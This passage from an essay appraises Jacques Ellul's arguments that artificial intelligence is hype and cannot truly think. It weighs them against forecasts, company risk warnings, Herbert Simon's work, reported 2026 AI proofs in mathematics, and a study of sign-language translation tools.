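People hyped AI, in the ordinary sense of the word, before much of it existed. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) reports that computer scientists including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky introduced the term in 1955 to present a research programme and raise money for it. Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, an essay that draws on Ellul, notes that the pioneers thought machines might match human intelligence within a generation.

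Recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Forecasters with good track records expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached 100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

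This counts against one part of Ellul's definition, the hundredfold exaggeration. Company leaders had the most reason to exaggerate, but Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. The finding doesn't affect the rest of the definition, because a forecast of revenue or test scores can be exactly right and still leave out the harm AI does to other people, or whether a problem needed AI at all.

One could test those parts of the thesis by collecting speeches and news reports about one problem, such as long waits to see a doctor. If speakers and reporters regularly mentioned the drawbacks of AI along with its benefits, and seriously considered hiring more doctors instead, Ellul would be wrong about that subject. He never did such a study. He chose quotations that suited him, and remarked in a footnote that occasional denunciations could not compete with the volume of talk in the media. He also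 thought that many artists who believed they were attacking technical society were really strengthening it. If criticism can count as part of the bluff, no collection of speeches could prove him wrong, so anyone who wants to test the thesis has to drop the claim that it can.

### When companies publicise the dangers

The leaders of AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their products, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that speakers hide the risks. Azaïs lists Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signers of a March 2023 open letter requesting a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

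In 1977 Ellul wrote that frightening fiction makes real technique easier to accept. Readers recoil from the monstrous society in a novel, see nothing like it around them, and feel reassured about the techniques they have. In *The Technological Bluff* he adds that people always resist a picture of a transformed humanity, whereas techniques succeed by being ordinary.

Azaïs makes much the same argument about AI. The tale of a machine that turns on its makers, Azaïs argues, discourages a more rational criticism, which would ask whether AI enslaves people or makes their abilities worthless. Azaïs accepts that warnings about such a machine are partly marketing but does not think that explains them. Azaïs reads the "singularity", an imagined moment when AI escapes human control, as an allegory of the present, in which people already let automatic systems decide for them.

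Unlike novelists, who invent their machines, some of those who signed the warnings were building the systems they warned about. A warning may also be true even if it distracts people from other harms, and there is some evidence that these warnings do not. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments could not measure the effect of years of such headlines, which is what Ellul had in mind, but they are better evidence than either he or Azaïs offers.

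Ellul's definition fits the warnings better in another respect, since a speaker can be frank about a danger and still treat technique as the only remedy. Altman and Brockman came close to this when they proposed limits on AI and called it imperative to keep building smarter systems. The March 2023 letter does not fit even this part of the definition, because it asked laboratories to pause, which is not a technical remedy.

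## Ellul's case against artificial intelligence

Ellul denied in both books that a machine can think. People who fear that AI will escape human control usually assume that it can, and so do people who look forward to it. In 1977 Ellul mostly listed things computers could not do, whereas in 1988 he granted them many abilities but argued that these did not amount to intelligence.

### The claims of 1977

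In *The Technological System*, Ellul mocked writers who expected computers to replace people. One of them, Rorvik, had described computers with personalities, friendships and mental crises, and believed that machines could already translate any text and pass legal judgments. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how a machine could in theory build a copy of itself. Ellul replied that this was not self-reproduction, because somebody always has to supply the instructions. But animals also get their instructions, in the form of genes, from their parents, so by that standard they do not reproduce either.

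Ellul then reviewed what computers had achieved, relying largely on critics such as Elgozy and Vacca. He reported that machine translations were "perfectly unintelligible" and that chess-playing machines were "still in the realm of fancy". Computers had proved only theorems that people already knew, and so had not advanced mathematics "by even one jot". A computer could react to events its programmer had foreseen but could not find the best response to anything else. Human thinking always contains some surprise, which he considered out of a computer's reach.

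He was roughly right about translation at the time. A committee advising the American government had concluded in 1966 that machines translated worse than people and at greater cost. However, Canada began to translate weather forecasts by machine in the year his book came out. He was wrong about chess, since a program had beaten a human opponent in a tournament in 1967.

The claim about theorems was out of date before the book appeared. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the 1850s. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to checking nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, and a computer did most of the checking, which took more than a thousand hours. There was no proof until the computer had done this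 work, so its contribution was substantial, even though a defender of Ellul could say that it supplied only labour and that the ideas were Appel and Haken's.

Ellul also argued that a human decision is never just the solution to a problem. A computer can supply a solution, he writes, but a person deciding cuts a Gordian knot, with incomplete information and for partly irrational reasons. His example is a decision about war, because nobody can measure in advance a panic like the one that blocked the French army in 1940. That limit applies to generals as well as computers, so the example shows only that wars are hard to predict. His better point is that no calculation settles whether a war is worth fighting. This is a reason for people to make such decisions themselves, however capable computers are.

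### The argument of 1988

Ellul returned to the subject in the chapter of *The Technological Bluff* called "Rationality". He groups "artificial intelligence" with "star wars" and the "conquest of space", as loose phrases that make techniques sound grander than they are. His argument against the phrase has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is an activity of a whole living person. Memories, hopes, fatigue and the wish to please or hurt others all feed it.
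2. It requires imagination, spontaneity and an undivided grasp of a situation.
3. A computer is not alive and has no experiences, so it can only simulate these things.
4. Whatever only simulates intelligence is not intelligent.
5. It is therefore "absurd" to talk about artificial intelligence.

Ellul uses "spontaneity" to mean the ideas that come to people from a dream, a meeting in the street or a play of colours, often on a matter they have hardly thought about. People have to work such an idea out rigorously afterwards, but he thinks a computer could never have the idea. He explains the undivided grasp of a situation with an example from music. Five notes tapped out separately do not make a musical phrase, and likewise nobody can recover an understanding of a situation by adding up the pieces an analyst has cut it into.

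In the same chapter, Ellul also credits computers with too much. He accepts their promoters' claims, although his book is about people who do the same. He writes that "fifth-generation" computers can "fully imitate" everything the human mind does, even associating ideas and writing their own programs. The name came from a Japanese government project, begun in 1982, to build machines that could reason and converse. A sceptical review in The New York Review of Books in 1983 quoted the promise that such machines would "make judgments" and understand speech, and pointed out that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced machines "that think, that learn and that create" as early as 1958. The Japanese project ran for about ten years and never produced a machine that could do what Ellul described.

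A page later he writes that AI in practice means expert systems, programs that apply knowledge collected from specialists. In a footnote he asks how a computer could ever read different people's handwriting. Banks were using computers to read handwritten cheques about ten years later. But these inconsistencies hardly affect his argument, because he thinks even a perfect imitation of thinking would not be thinking.

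### Herbert Simon on intuition

Ellul's opponent in the chapter is Herbert Simon, the American winner of the 1978 Nobel prize for economics. (The English translation calls him "Hubert", and he is not Julian Simon.) Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994) reports that in January 1956 Simon told a class he was teaching that he had built a machine that could think. He and two colleagues had written a program that found proofs for theorems in logic. The theorems were already known, as Ellul said, but the program proved one of them more briefly than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had in their published proof. In an interview with Staples for *Computer Intelligence* (1983), Simon said he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do.

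Ellul was answering an article that Simon published in *Le Monde* in April 1984. According to Ellul, Simon argued that discovery is laborious work on a large store of facts and earlier models, which a computer can do as well, and that what people call intuition is recognition. In Simon's argument, an expert notices a cue that gives instant access to what the expert knows about similar situations.

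Simon had evidence for this from chess. Masters who look at a position from a real game for a few seconds can reconstruct most of it from memory, but they lose most of their advantage when the pieces are in random positions. They seem to remember familiar patterns rather than single pieces. Kahneman and Klein (2009) note that Simon's definition of intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory came out of research on skill.

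Ellul rejects this account "completely" but does not say what else chess masters might be doing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose work he recommends in a footnote, had a rival theory. *Expertise and intuition* compares that theory with the account Ellul rejects. Both treat intuition as a mark of expertise, but they differ on whether experts grasp a situation whole or in parts. The paper finds that both theories have trouble explaining the evidence. Ellul's belief that experts grasp a situation whole was therefore defensible, but he had no good reason to be so sure of it.

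Simon also thought that a computer could simulate emotions if it were given symbols like the signals the nervous system receives, and that a program could learn from its successes and modify itself. Ellul was most indignant at Simon's claim that a computer could write *In Search of Lost Time* if it knew French as well as Proust did and had experiences like those that move people. He answered that the taste of a madeleine brought back Proust's memories, and that a computer cannot taste one. He added that Proust decided to write the book, and that to do the same, a computer would have to refuse an order and reply, "No, I want to write a novel!"

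Simon's claim was conditional, and he did not say that any computer had had such experiences. Nor did he think that people were purely rational. Guénette and Calvez explain in *Entretien avec Herbert A. Simon* that he criticised economists for assuming perfectly rational people and proposed "bounded rationality" instead. He would already have known, then, that people are not rational, as Ellul reminded him. The objection was also familiar. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, a talk from the same month as Simon's article, Chace (1984) joked that humanists like himself compulsively point out that computers will never have intuition and common sense.

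### The mathematics of 2026

Some of Ellul's claims are about performance, such as whether a computer can prove a new theorem or come up with a surprising idea. Others are about life and experience, such as whether it can feel hope or boredom. Mathematics is a good test of the claims about performance because a proof is either valid or not.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can give even slightly better approximations than the standard ones, unless fast methods exist for a huge range of problems that seem to have none. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, includes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this field often use codes,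 which spread a message over so many symbols that a reader can detect errors by sampling a few. Moshkovitz reported that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code" rather than using either of the codes she might have expected. She still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

In November OpenAI's AI surprised Aaronson by proving that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows as the tables of numbers get larger, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had thought that proving the exponent to be anything above 2 would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. He titled his post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

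The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how many prime numbers there are up to a given number *n*. Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* is prime by chance, with probability 1/ln *x*. The hypothesis says that the real count differs from the count this would give by not much more than the square root of *n*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step.

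Alpöge writes that he had hoped to solve the problem since his student days, and that he steered the work towards a case resembling a simpler one they already understood. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". The argument depends on a long chain of transformations of a certain kind, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge expected that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

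Ellul feared that people would accept whatever a computer told them because they could not prove it wrong. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities did check carefully, and certified within a day that both the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked it. But people still had to rely on computer programs, because nobody could read 17 million lines of code.

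These results refute what Ellul wrote about mathematics and his claim that computers cannot surprise anyone. His predictions about chess and translation had failed earlier. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and language models now translate ordinary prose well enough for most everyday purposes. People also give these models requests that no programmer foresaw and often get useful answers, though these may fall short of the "optimal reaction" that Ellul asked for, as people's own responses usually do.

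A defender of Ellul could still point to the choice of problem, which Ellul said was often irrational. Alpöge's attachment to the Riemann hypothesis fits this well. But Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) also mentions cases in which programs formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human help, although people had still decided to run the programs.

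In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains about people who dismiss each thing AI does and then name something else as the real test. Ellul's argument shifted in a somewhat similar way. In 1977 he said that computers could not do certain things, and in 1988 he said that they only imitated them. The later claim was more than an excuse, because he had already written in 1977 that a computer reaches its results by a process unlike thinking. He also quoted Elgozy's remark that the human mind knows it is calculating and knows what the calculations mean.

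People do not yet understand the Riemann proof, but this doesn't show whether Claude understood it, so the proof does not support Elgozy. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide, written with AI models, that still leaves thirteen parts of the argument unproved in ordinary mathematical terms. Judged by performance, an OpenAI model had some grasp of the Unique Games paper as a whole. Moshkovitz found the paper almost unreadable, so she asked the model to state two of its central claims, and it pieced them together from all over the text.

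### Whether a simulation can be intelligent

Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, described his mixed feelings when AI solved a group of problems in his field, one of which he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. "I feel their importance in my bones", he wrote. Ellul thought this kind of attachment fed human thinking. Either the model had something like it, or such problems can be solved without it. Ellul would certainly have chosen the second explanation, but then he could no longer infer from a computer's lack of feelings that there are intellectual tasks it cannot do.

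Ellul could still say that a computer which does everything a mathematician does is not intelligent, because it can "only simulate human intelligence". But the word "only" assumes what he wants to prove. The American philosopher John Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. A computer that simulates addition does add, however, and a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a proof. Ellul has to show that intelligence is more like a storm than like addition. His reason is that intelligence belongs to living people, which is closer to a definition than to a discovery. Anyone may define the word that way, but the definition gives Simon no reason to change his mind.

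Nobody has a good test for the claims about experience. A model that has learned from human writing can describe joy whether or not it feels any, and its makers can train it to deny having feelings. Researchers could look inside it for whatever produces experience in a brain, but they do not agree on what that is. Ellul may well be right that computers have no joys or fears, but he did not show it, and the mathematics of 2026 is not evidence either way. His Proust example mixes the question of ability with the question of experience. Readers could judge whether a machine's novel was as good as Proust's, but not whether the taste of a cake had moved the machine.

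### Binary machines and dialectical thinking

In 1977 Ellul also argued that computers exclude dialectical thinking, which for him meant thinking that develops and holds opposites together. A binary machine works with yes or no and follows the principle of noncontradiction, so it always forces a choice. He called the computer "Manichean, repetitive, and noncomprehensive".

This argument confuses the machinery with what people can express with it. A telegraph operator could send all of Hegel's works in dots and dashes. Nerve cells, roughly speaking, either fire or do not, so the same reasoning would imply that people cannot think dialectically either. A program can store two contradictory statements and give each a probability, and language models can argue for a view, then against it, and then for something in between.

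Ellul had a better point about the people who use computers. He thought that using computers for a long time would encourage either-or thinking, to which people are already prone. A doctor whose screen offers only "fit for work" and "unfit for work" cannot record that a patient can work on good days. But the computer's binary circuits don't cause this problem, since a paper form with two boxes has it too, and the screen's designer could have added a space for comments.

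### Sign language translation

In *Normativity and Productivism*, Seron and Fynes (2026) of the University of York apply Ellul's argument about intelligence to AI tools that translate sign languages for deaf people. Like Ellul, they hold that a program has no imagination, spontaneity, fears or desires, and that its intelligence is therefore only an imitation.

Seron and Fynes add that signers convey meaning with their gaze, face, body and rhythm as well as their hands, and that a system that treats signing as a series of separate gestures loses much of this meaning. They also think developers have trained these systems on the wrong material. The BSL Corpus, a collection of British Sign Language, records informal conversations between people from different regions, but it is now out of date. Its more popular successor, BOBSL, contains only hearing interpreters using formal signing for broadcasts.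 A system trained on such material may treat regional or colloquial signing as a mistake, and deaf people may start to simplify their signing to suit it.

Seron and Fynes take the idea of a "radical monopoly" from the social critic Ivan Illich. A tool has a radical monopoly when people must adapt to it or be left out. If a hospital replaced its interpreters with an animated figure on a screen, deaf patients would have to make do with it, and hearing staff would have even less reason to learn to sign.

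Seron and Fynes attribute the tools' failure both to developers using the wrong recordings and to machines having no fears or desires. Better recordings should improve the tools if the first explanation is right, but make little difference if the second is. Seron and Fynes ask for new recordings of real conversations and for deaf people to take part in the design, so in practice they seem to favour the first explanation, which does not depend on Ellul's view of intelligence.

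They are also more cautious than he was, concluding that one cannot settle whether such tools are in principle unable to support deaf people's autonomy. Their paper is a philosophical analysis without tests or interviews, and they call for research led by deaf people into how the tools work in daily life. They point to a better model in Be My Eyes, an app that lets people with impaired sight choose between an AI and a sighted volunteer.
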